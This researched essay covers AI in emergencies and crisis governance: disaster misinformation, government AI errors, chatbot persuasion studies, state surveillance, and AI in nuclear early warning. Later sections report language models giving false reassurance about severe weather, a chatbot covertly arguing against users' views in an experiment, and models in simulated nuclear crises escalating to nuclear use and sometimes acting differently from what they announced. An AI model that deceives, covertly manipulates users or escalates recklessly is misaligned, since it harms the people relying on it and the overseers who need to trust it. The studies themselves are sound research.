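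Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes a series of viral videos with fake severe weather alerts for individual American states. In November 2026, the emergency agency in Fannin County, Georgia, warned that AI-made images and false reports were complicating flood recovery. But the Atlanta Focal's *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery* (2026) gives no example of a delayed rescue or a misdirected crew.

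Rumours also spread well without AI. After the Maui wildfires of 2023, people claimed that the government had started the fires with an energy weapon and would seize the homes of anyone who applied for aid. *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026) lists generative AI as one of several reasons the problem has grown, along with weaker moderation on social media and short-staffed agencies. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) points out that platforms also pay creators for attention, so a dramatic fake can earn most when people are looking for urgent news. These other causes make it hard to say how much of the harm from disaster rumours is due to AI.

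### Errors that governments publish themselves

In January 2026, the US National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho with a map showing nonexistent towns called "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". The agency confirmed that a local office had used AI to draw the base map. Mellen's *‘Whata Bod’: An AI-generated NWS map invented fake towns in Idaho* reports that the post went up on a Saturday and came down the following Monday, the day journalists asked about it. The winds were fairly mild, so the mistake probably did little harm.

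A more dangerous error followed in October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast. An emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. The graphic was wrong, and a meteorologist noticed only after the manager had published it. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but that experts think many staff use it anyway. Staff who break a rule are unlikely to report the resulting mistakes, so there may be many more errors than these two.

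Such errors can influence a decision more easily than a stranger's picture can. Network Rail doubts unsolicited photographs by default, but a sheriff has little reason to check a map from the county's emergency manager.

Reports that governments commission can also contain invented evidence. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to Australia's employment department on the software used to penalise people on benefits. After the department published the report, a university researcher found that it cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt, the unlawful debt scheme. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used a language model. The US government's May 2025 report on children's health also cited nonexistent studies, although officials blamed formatting and did not confirm that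 AI was responsible.

Neither report concerned an emergency, and the Australian department said that the corrections did not change Deloitte's recommendations. Checking that 150 references exist would take about 12 hours at five minutes each, and would cost little compared with Deloitte's fee. Checking that each source supports the claim takes much longer, and a minister who needs advice the same night may not have time for either check.

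### What chatbots tell the public

People may also ask a chatbot whether they are in danger. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested a language model on 69 cases in which the National Weather Service had issued an alert. Without access to the alerts, the model gave false reassurance in 26 cases (38%), by describing calm conditions or saying there was no immediate threat. It gave no false reassurance when it had the alerts. Telling the model to admit that it could not see alerts did not help, as it mentioned this limitation in 12 answers but still gave false reassurance in 31 (45%). Governments can therefore help most by making official alerts easy for chatbots to use.

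Whoever controls a chatbot could also use it to deliberately mislead people and turn them against a vaccine or an evacuation order. The results of two recent studies seem to conflict on how easily AI changes people's minds.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far people agreed with a policy before and after discussing it with an AI or a human persuader. Compared with a neutral chat, elite debaters moved agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

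The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were false. In an emergency, a chatbot could therefore persuade people by making many claims quickly, even if a lot of them were wrong.

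The experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, was closer to ordinary use. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation:

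| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical words about the policy per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect was small mainly because passing mentions were weakly persuasive. Even among the people whom the covert chatbot reached with its argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Limited reach also halved the effect, as 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income.

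The two studies are compatible, because AI is very persuasive in a long conversation about the subject, but such conversations are rare in everyday life. They may be much more common in a crisis, when people ask AI about the danger themselves. The effect also needs to last only hours to change whether someone evacuates, so the decline in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, would matter little. People are probably harder to persuade about their own safety than about a policy, though, because they can look outside, ask neighbours and listen to the radio.

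No study has tested AI persuasion during a real emergency, and nobody has shown that chatbots reduced compliance with official advice. The risk still deserves attention because trust seems to have mattered in COVID-19. Officials could watch for it by regularly asking the main chatbots the same questions about an emergency and checking whether the answers suddenly change. They could also use AI to counter rumours. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

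### Sorting reports and writing alerts

AI can also help officials find useful information. After Haiti's 2010 earthquake, the non-profit Ushahidi mapped text messages and social media posts to show where people needed help. AI can now automate much of that work, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster*. *CrisisFake* (2026) notes that one system, VictimFinder, identified rescue requests among posts from Hurricane Harvey with an F1 score of 0.919. If its precision and recall were equal, it missed about eight requests in 100. But finding rescue requests is easier than working out whether they are genuine.

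There is little evidence from use in real disasters. A newer tool sorts posts by the type of event and the kind of help needed, but Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) states that nobody has used it during a disaster yet.

Language models might also improve official warnings, which are often hard to understand. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* (Snair, Miller and Erwin) gives an example in which a chemical leak alert tells people to "initiate SIP protocols". SIP means "shelter in place", and an AI tool could have suggested "stay indoors and close the windows" instead.

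Texas Connect (2025) reports research in which people often found AI-generated messages more credible than human-written ones. This is useful if the message is right, but people may also readily follow a well-written alert that names the wrong shelter. Alerts are short, so a second official can check the place, time and instruction in a minute or two, which would catch the most dangerous mistakes.

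### Why more fakes can bury true reports

Suppose an emergency centre receives 40 true rescue requests and 10 fake ones, and its staff can check 50. They find all the true ones. Now suppose the number of fakes rises to 160 and staff can still check only 50, chosen at random. A filter might remove 80% of the fakes but also wrongly remove 10% of the true requests:

| | True requests left | Fakes left | True requests staff find |
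|---|---|---|---|
| Few fakes | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Many fakes, no filter | 40 | 160 | 10 |
| Many fakes, with filter | 36 | 32 | About 26 |

Without a filter, 30 genuine requests go unchecked. The filter helps a lot, but it removes four genuine requests before anyone sees them.

More fakes also give officials a good reason to doubt each request. In the example, the share of true requests falls from 80% to 20%, so a dispatcher who used to send a boat at once may start to wait for a second source. People in the worst-hit places may be the least able to provide one, because their phones and power have failed. An official who does not want to act on a photograph of a leaking dam can also more easily dismiss it as AI-made.

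There seems to be no well-documented case of emergency staff ignoring a true report because they thought AI had generated it. False alarms that did not involve AI show how this habit can develop. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, the evacuation siren has gone off wrongly so many times that one resident told Nautilus she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The public may also doubt officials more. In November 2026, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency had to deny that a routine alert test signaled a "secret emergency". However, Raw Story's *'Secret emergency' doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026) quotes a political scientist who cautions that viral posts do not prove that many people believe them.

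Software that detects AI-written text is a risky way to filter requests for help, because it could flag a genuine plea that a flood victim used AI to translate or spell-check. *CrisisFake* tests for this problem by including real posts that AI has lightly proofread. Detectors could also miss a false plea that a prankster wrote by hand. Emergency staff would do better to check whether the address exists, whether the water has reached it, and whether anyone answers the phone. If nobody answers, they should treat the request as unconfirmed rather than false, because a real victim may have lost their phone or its signal.

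## Does a state that sees and controls more handle crises better?

Officials who can't trust the reports they receive may want to collect more data themselves and have more power to act on it. A government that knows where people live and whom they meet can find an outbreak sooner and send help more precisely. It can also carry out a bad plan more thoroughly, or use the data against its critics. New York's fire service in the 1970s and China's COVID-19 health codes suggest that how well such a government handles a crisis depends largely on whether anyone outside it can correct its mistakes.

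### Legibility and its dangers

According to *Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998), early states knew little about their subjects' wealth, land or even identity. Permanent surnames, land registers and standard measures changed that, and made it easier to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and control epidemics. Scott uses the term "legibility" for the degree to which a society has been recorded and simplified so that its government can see and manage it.

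Legibility increases a state's capacity to do both good and harm. Scott credits the CDC's network of sample hospitals with first identifying toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. He also reproduces a map that Amsterdam's statistics office made in May 1941, under Nazi occupation, with one dot for every ten Jews. The map and lists of residents guided the round-up of the city's Jews, 65,000 of whom the Nazis eventually deported. Scott notes that officials could in principle have used the same information to feed the city's Jews.

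Scott mainly criticizes what he calls high modernism, an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific principles. From 1973 to 1976, Tanzania moved five million farmers and their families into planned villages so it could provide schools, clinics and clean water. Many ended up far from their fields, and crowding encouraged cholera and livestock disease. The planners had ignored what Scott calls *mētis*, the practical knowledge people gain only from experience. Even a factory depends on such knowledge, so workers can nearly halt production by following every rule exactly.

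Scott argues that the worst disasters require four conditions at once: a legible society, a high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist. Emergencies can help create the last two conditions, because they justify special powers and leave people less able to organise. An epidemic, for example, may give a government good reason to ban public meetings.

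Scott doesn't oppose all planning. He chose his cases to explain failure, so they can't show how often planning fails. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, DeLong (1999) points out that Scott opens with German foresters who ruined their forests, when he could have described the English farmers who raised yields through systematic experiment.

### Can AI supply the missing knowledge?

DeLong also thinks that Scott largely repeats an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and is scattered among millions of people. A central office has to work from statistics, which lump together things whose differences may matter. Hayek therefore wanted to leave most decisions to the people on the spot and let market prices coordinate them. Scott is less fond of markets, which he says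 also simplify and standardise things.

Part of this objection need not apply to states that use AI. Scott describes official facts as typically static and aggregate, such as a district's average income in the last census. Machine learning can use separate records for each person, as Togo's programme did, and update its estimates every day, as Greece's Eva system did.

But it can still use only what someone has recorded. Togo's phone records did not show whether a family had recently begun to eat better, although a neighbour might have known. Some knowledge doesn't exist until people act, since nobody can look up how a town will respond to its first evacuation order. Eva handled this problem better than most systems because it kept checking its own risk estimates. A central system can reasonably allocate vaccines from national stock records, but local staff need the authority to change its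 decisions when they know something the records omit.

AI may also make mistakes harder for the public to notice. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) compares Scott's bureaucracies with "high-tech modernism", the use of machine learning to sort people and organise social life. The new categories are narrower and change with people's behaviour, but the people in them often don't know the categories exist. American lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them Black, and anyone could see this on a map. Credit scores later judged people individually, and some lenders now use signals as obscure as a phone's average battery level. Unfair differences can persist, but the people affected find it harder to see that they share a complaint.

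The same could happen with disaster aid. Residents can protest together if the government excludes their district, but if it excludes the same families because of hundreds of details in their phone records, each family may think it was just unlucky. Even Australia's much simpler automated debt notices went on for years.

### New York's fire models

*Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* describes a project that the New York City Fire Department and the New York City-Rand Institute, a research body set up with the RAND Corporation, began in 1968. They wanted to know how many fire companies (crews with an engine or ladder truck) the city needed, where to put them, and how many to send to each alarm. Demand for fire services was already rising steeply.

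*A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) describes a computer model for comparing such policies. Ideally, the researchers would have compared deaths and damage, but deaths are too rare to compare easily, so they used internal measures of performance instead. The main one was how quickly companies could reach a fire. That is a sensible measure, but it doesn't show whether enough firefighters arrived or whether the building survived.

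Two of the institute's researchers, Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum, found a simple rule for the distance that the nearest company has to travel:

average distance = k × √(A / n),

where A is the district's area, n is the number of companies free to respond, and k depends on the street layout. Suppose two districts are the same size, and k × √A is one mile in both. The busy district has 10 companies and 5,000 fires a year. The quiet one has two companies, almost always free, and 500 fires. The city has to close one company:

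| Company closed in | Average distance before | Average distance after | Extra miles to fires per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy district, if all 10 companies are free | 0.32 miles | 0.33 miles | 86 |
| Busy district, if 5 are usually out at fires | 0.45 miles | 0.50 miles | 264 |
| Quiet district | 0.71 miles | 1.00 miles | 146 |

Closing a fire company in the busy district looks like the better choice if planners assume that every company is free, but the worse one once they account for companies already out at fires. Kolesar and Blum's formula accounted for this, so the institute knew about the problem. But an average still hides the worst nights, when nearly every company is out.

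In November 1972 the department disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. According to a summary in the trade magazine Fire Engineering (2012), the researchers Deborah and Rodrick Wallace counted 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975, generally from areas with many fires. In 1975 the city also reduced engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five. The Wallaces argue that these cuts set off an epidemic of fires that spread from one neighbourhood to the next.

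By 1980 seven census tracts in the Bronx had lost 97% of their buildings, according to Gizmodo's *How Bad Data Caused the Fires That Leveled the Bronx*. PBS's *Who Burnt the Bronx?* reports that nearly 250,000 people lost their homes in the South Bronx. Penguin Random House's summary of *The Fires*, a book by the journalist Joe Flood, puts the number at more than 600,000 for the whole city. It blames the intentional withdrawal of fire protection from poor areas, which was based on RAND's models.

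Others dispute this. Wolfe's *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood* accuses Flood of presenting false or misleading facts and of flawed analysis. Verso Books' *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* puts more blame on politicians. It reports that the institute sent fire data to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, who used them in a 1970 memo recommending "benign neglect". This shows how the data reached the White House, but it doesn't show that Moynihan chose which stations to close.

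The rise in fires was under way before 1972, so the closures cannot have started it, and landlords were also abandoning buildings. But removing companies from the busiest areas could easily have let small fires destroy whole buildings. The city nearly went bankrupt in 1975, so it would probably have cut the fire service without any model. The models probably mainly affected where the first cuts fell, and they gave those cuts a technical justification. Before making the later cuts, the city could have tested the models against what mattered to residents by comparing fire losses near the stations closed in 1972 with losses elsewhere.

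### China's health codes

Hangzhou introduced the first widely used health code on 11 February 2020, through the payment app Alipay, and about 200 cities adopted codes within weeks. People reported their symptoms and recent travel, and software combined the answers with other records. A green code let its holder move freely, while yellow typically meant a week of quarantine and red meant two. Guards checked the codes at stations, shops and housing compounds. *The New York Times* reported in March 2020 that users often could not find out why their colour had changed, and that the app seemed to share data with the police.

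The codes came too late to explain China's first success against the virus. A joint mission by China and the World Health Organization found that the epidemic had peaked between 23 January and 2 February. In a 2020 modelling study in *Nature*, Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 67 times as many cases by the end of February without its restrictions and its efforts to find and isolate patients. The codes may have helped cities reopen safely afterwards, but China was also using mass testing, border quarantine and local lockdowns, so no one can separate the codes' effect from that of the other measures.

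This control saved many lives. China reported fewer than 5,000 COVID-19 deaths in the first two years, and even if that was a large undercount, its death rate was far below those of most rich countries at the time. But political control had also slowed the initial response. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease, and officials did not confirm that it was spreading between people until 20 January. Lai and colleagues estimated that acting one week earlier would have reduced cases by 66%. If officials had acted on doctors' warnings, China might therefore have gained more than it later did from the codes.

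In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze customers' deposits. When depositors planned a June protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, many found that their health codes had turned red, although they had no known contact with the virus. The city's disciplinary authorities later announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a code on arriving in Zhengzhou. The other 871, about two-thirds, had scanned one from elsewhere and so were not in the city.

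The authorities removed the most senior of five officials from his posts and demoted or formally censured the other four, but announced no criminal charges. The punishments show that the central government did not openly defend this use of the codes, but they came only after a national outcry. About a thousand depositors protested in Zhengzhou on 10 July and were met with violence. The next day, the authorities said they would start repaying the smaller accounts.

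Officials chose to change the colours, and the system let them confine protesters without arresting anyone. No algorithm had misjudged the protesters' risk of infection, so a more accurate model would not have prevented this. Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, notes that Farrell and Fourcade's idea seems designed for advanced, fairly liberal economies. In Henan, the people affected could see how they had been classified but had little power to contest it.

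### Surveillance as protection against catastrophe

Some future dangers might require far more surveillance than China uses. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom (2019)) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The paper's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and getting states to cooperate.

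If someone discovered how to build a nuclear weapon from common materials, and one person in a million would use it regardless of punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. Bostrom argues that only very effective preventive policing could stop them. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious. If the cost fell to $140 per person a year, he calculates, it would be less than 1% of world output, and savings from reducing ordinary crime might cover it.

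He also argues that governments may not be able to wait for the danger to appear, because such a system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom accepts that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", but thinks a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a more dangerous one begun in panic. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

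Even a very accurate system would have trouble with such rare offenders. If it detected 99% of the 8,000 and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for every real plotter. It would also miss 80 people who could each destroy a city. Human reviewers could clear many of the innocent people, but they would not catch the 80 because they would only review people the system had flagged.

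*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, correctly objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, but Bostrom's argument needs only a few. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that oppressive surveillance could make more people want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel, so the size of the effect is unknown. Whether it would cancel the benefit of surveillance also depends on how many attacks the surveillance stops. Doubling the number of plotters would cancel the benefit of a system that stops half of all attacks, but if the system stops 99%, their number would have to grow a hundredfold.

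A more serious objection is that the people running the system may misuse it. In Henan, officials were misusing a much weaker tool within two and a half years of its introduction. Bostrom acknowledges that the system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow a better alternative. He also doubts that domestic surveillance would prevent wars between states, and thinks it might make them worse.

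Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as tracking key biotechnology equipment, checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, and improving outbreak monitoring. These would not stop every black ball, but they are a much better place to start than recording everyone, because they cover only a small number of people and materials connected to a known danger.

### Too strong or too weak

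A government that avoids mass surveillance could still fail by becoming too weak. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines both dangers, focusing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds highly skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. The paper borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Free societies survive in this corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", a state that overpowers society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or provide basic services.

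AI could push a country towards despotism by making it easy to enforce every rule. Drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and police usually ignore it. When Tesla's driving software did the same, American regulators made the company recall the software in 2022. In an epidemic, a system that automatically fined everyone who broke a curfew would also fine a man taking medicine to his neighbour, unless someone had thought to write an exception.

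AI could also weaken the state by helping people hide from it. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", in which governments use AI to analyse society while others use it to create false identities and complicated financial structures. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also produce more activity than officials can follow. The same state might watch ordinary people closely while missing criminals who can afford to hide.

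Their argument is mostly theoretical, but they cite a field study of software that helped a tax department find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms the model had flagged did not exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for such cases, so the extra information added little to its capacity. Distrust is another limit because people who fear how officials will use their data have reason to withhold it.

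Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that reveals only what an official needs to know. The yes-or-no Social Security checks on pandemic claims worked much the same way.

### Do emergency powers end with the emergency?

Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. The app used Bluetooth to exchange codes with nearby phones so that health officials could find an infected person's contacts. Ministers promised to use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, a minister told Parliament that the police could also obtain the data under ordinary criminal law. They had already done so in a murder case.

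In February 2021 Parliament limited police use of the data to investigating seven categories of serious crime and made other uses punishable by up to two years in prison. The government shut the system down in February 2023 and deleted the data, apart from records linked to the murder case. The emergency use did end, but it lasted almost three years and was expanded without users' agreement.

Other governments have had mixed records of limiting pandemic data and emergency powers to the pandemic. Police in Western Australia obtained data from a COVID-19 check-in app before the state banned the practice in June 2021. In May 2020, Hangzhou officials proposed a permanent health code that would score people on exercise, drinking and sleep, but the public strongly criticized the idea. China stopped requiring health codes for most purposes in December 2022, and the city of Wuxi said in March 2023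 that it had destroyed more than a billion pieces of personal data from the pandemic. In May 2022, just before its pandemic state of emergency expired, Hungary's government declared a new one over the war in Ukraine.

An expiry date helps only if the government cannot easily renew the power or find a new reason for it. Limits on other uses work best if lawmakers set them before people hand over their data. Singapore's Parliament acted ten months after the launch, and the public learned of the police's access because a member of Parliament asked about it.

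## Would AI make nuclear crises easier or harder to manage?

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, and leaders may have only minutes to decide whether a warning of an attack is real. AI could expose false alarms sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. But it could also remove the independent checks that exposed false alarms in the past, and language models have often escalated in simulated crises. The main nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed on what AI may do before a human decides.

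### From sensor to president

*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American warning system. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines soon after lift-off. Radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missile. Officers at several command centres, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), judge whether the signals show an attack. Only the president can order a nuclear strike, and coded messages carry that order to missile silos, bombers and submarines.

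A Russian land-based missile would reach the United States in a little under 30 minutes. The president would have the least time to decide whether to launch under attack, which means firing American land-based missiles before the incoming ones can destroy them.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Within minutes of lift-off |
| Officers judge whether the warning is real | Under 6 minutes in a 1979 false alarm, by the official account |
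| The president weighs the options | 2–3 minutes at best |
| Crews launch land-based missiles | 2 minutes |
| Crews launch submarine missiles | 12 minutes |

The launch times come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which calculates that they leave at most 18 to 28 minutes for every other step. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis estimated the president's share. Detecting the attack, checking it and briefing the president use up most of the rest. Cortino and Murphy warn that hypersonic missiles, which are harder to track, could reduce the time further.

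### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

In a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter why officers had rejected a false warning of a missile attack. The screens showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and neither did the warning satellites. Two other command centres received data directly from the sensors, so officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute. Fairly calm relations with the Soviet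 Union also made people sceptical.

Brown had reason to reassure the president, and other accounts are more worrying. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, whereas Brown wrote in his memo that no nuclear forces did. The Pentagon then restricted the use of test computers on the live system, but this could not prevent false alarms with other causes. Kimball writes that in June 1980, during another false alarm, an aide woke the national security adviser at 3 a.m. to tell him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way.

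Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that monitored the satellites, judged the warning false. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he did so partly because his briefings had said that an American attack would be massive, and because ground radars detected no missiles. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. The sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up in a rare way, perhaps for the first time since the system began operating the year before, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

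Tension was much higher in 1983 than in 1979. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) note in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Soviet forces had recently shot down a Korean airliner and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov's job was to report a warning, not to launch missiles, so a mistake by him would not by itself have started a war. Podvig (2025) argues that judging the danger of such incidents requires looking at a country's whole nuclear command system.

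In both cases, other sensors contradicted the warning. Software could compare the sensors almost instantly, so AI might have rejected both alarms faster than people did. Petrov's other reason depended on what he knew about how a war would probably start. It was partly a guess, and an attacker who began by firing a few missiles at command centres would have proved him wrong.

The training tape would have been a harder test for some kinds of AI. The simulated attack looked realistic, so software that judged only whether a pattern resembled an attack might have mistaken it for a real one. No country has ever launched a mass nuclear attack, so developers would have to train such software largely on simulations like the one on that tape.

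### Where AI could enter

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes machine learning software, which Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. AI could also compare a heat signal with those of past launches, or detect a faulty sensor. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to find threats that analysts might miss.

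Suppose a detector never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, the detector would raise more than 36 false alarms for every true one, because real attacks are so rare. Similarly, most buildings flagged on a damage map can be intact if few buildings were damaged.

If a second detector had the same error rate as the first but its mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on the same day only about once in 274,000 years. But if one program reads every sensor and sends the same assessment to all the command centres, a flaw in that program can mislead everyone at once. In 1979 officers caught the error because they did not have to rely on NORAD's screens.

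Waiting for a second sensor also takes time, because radars can detect a missile only after it rises above their horizon. Commanders already trade accuracy for speed in some cases. The Nautilus Institute (2026) found that, for regional warnings, a US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning allows possible false alarms in return for earlier alerts.

Better analysis of intelligence might save more time than faster sensors, because signs of an attack could appear well before any launch. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for Congress (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), recommends improving this early warning so that officials can start preparing options sooner. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told reporters that AI could help analyse large amounts of surveillance data (The Washington Times, 2024).

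But a summary can leave out the most important fact. Agahi notes that AI may recognise a launch without understanding the political and military situation that determines whether it is a threat or a test. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could also amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information. Agahi's example is the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. A strike on 28 February hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. The strike shows how much harm an unchecked assessment can do, whether a person or a program made the mistake.

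AI could also prepare and update the president's options as a crisis develops. If that saved three minutes of briefing, it would at least double the time the president has to think. The gain would disappear if commanders began to expect an earlier decision, or if a rival sped up its own plans in response. Whoever drafts the list of options also influences the decision, because a president with three minutes to think is unlikely to ask for an option that isn't on it.

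During a nuclear crisis, AI could translate messages between governments immediately and point out phrases that the other side might read as a threat. It could also mistranslate a crucial condition, and if both governments used the same model, both might miss the error. Neither effect has been important in a known nuclear crisis, so both are speculative.

Some leaders might want automation because it removes human control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An opponent may doubt that a leader would carry out a threat, but has less reason to doubt that an automatic system would. But if a leader cannot stop the system, they also cannot stop it after a false alarm.

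### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had language models run fictional countries in simplified conflicts and found that several tended to escalate. A follow-up, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), examined ways to reduce this tendency. Companies have since replaced the models in the 2024 experiment, so its results are weak evidence about current ones.

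*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, through seven kinds of crisis.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. An accident rule sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended.

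At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. The models behaved differently:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic threat | Games in which it reached all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
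| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Of the three cases in the last column, Gemini chose all-out war in one, and GPT-5.2 reached it in the other two because the accident rule escalated a less extreme nuclear action. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. The result still matters for nuclear warning, where the deadline is minutes away, because a model that seems cautious in an ordinary test may not stay cautious in a crisis.

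The high rate of nuclear use is partly due to the game's design. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model could therefore escalate because it had worked out how to win the game, yet be less willing to recommend a nuclear strike to a real president.

Payne's games also had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues did compare language models with national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. But that study used older models too.

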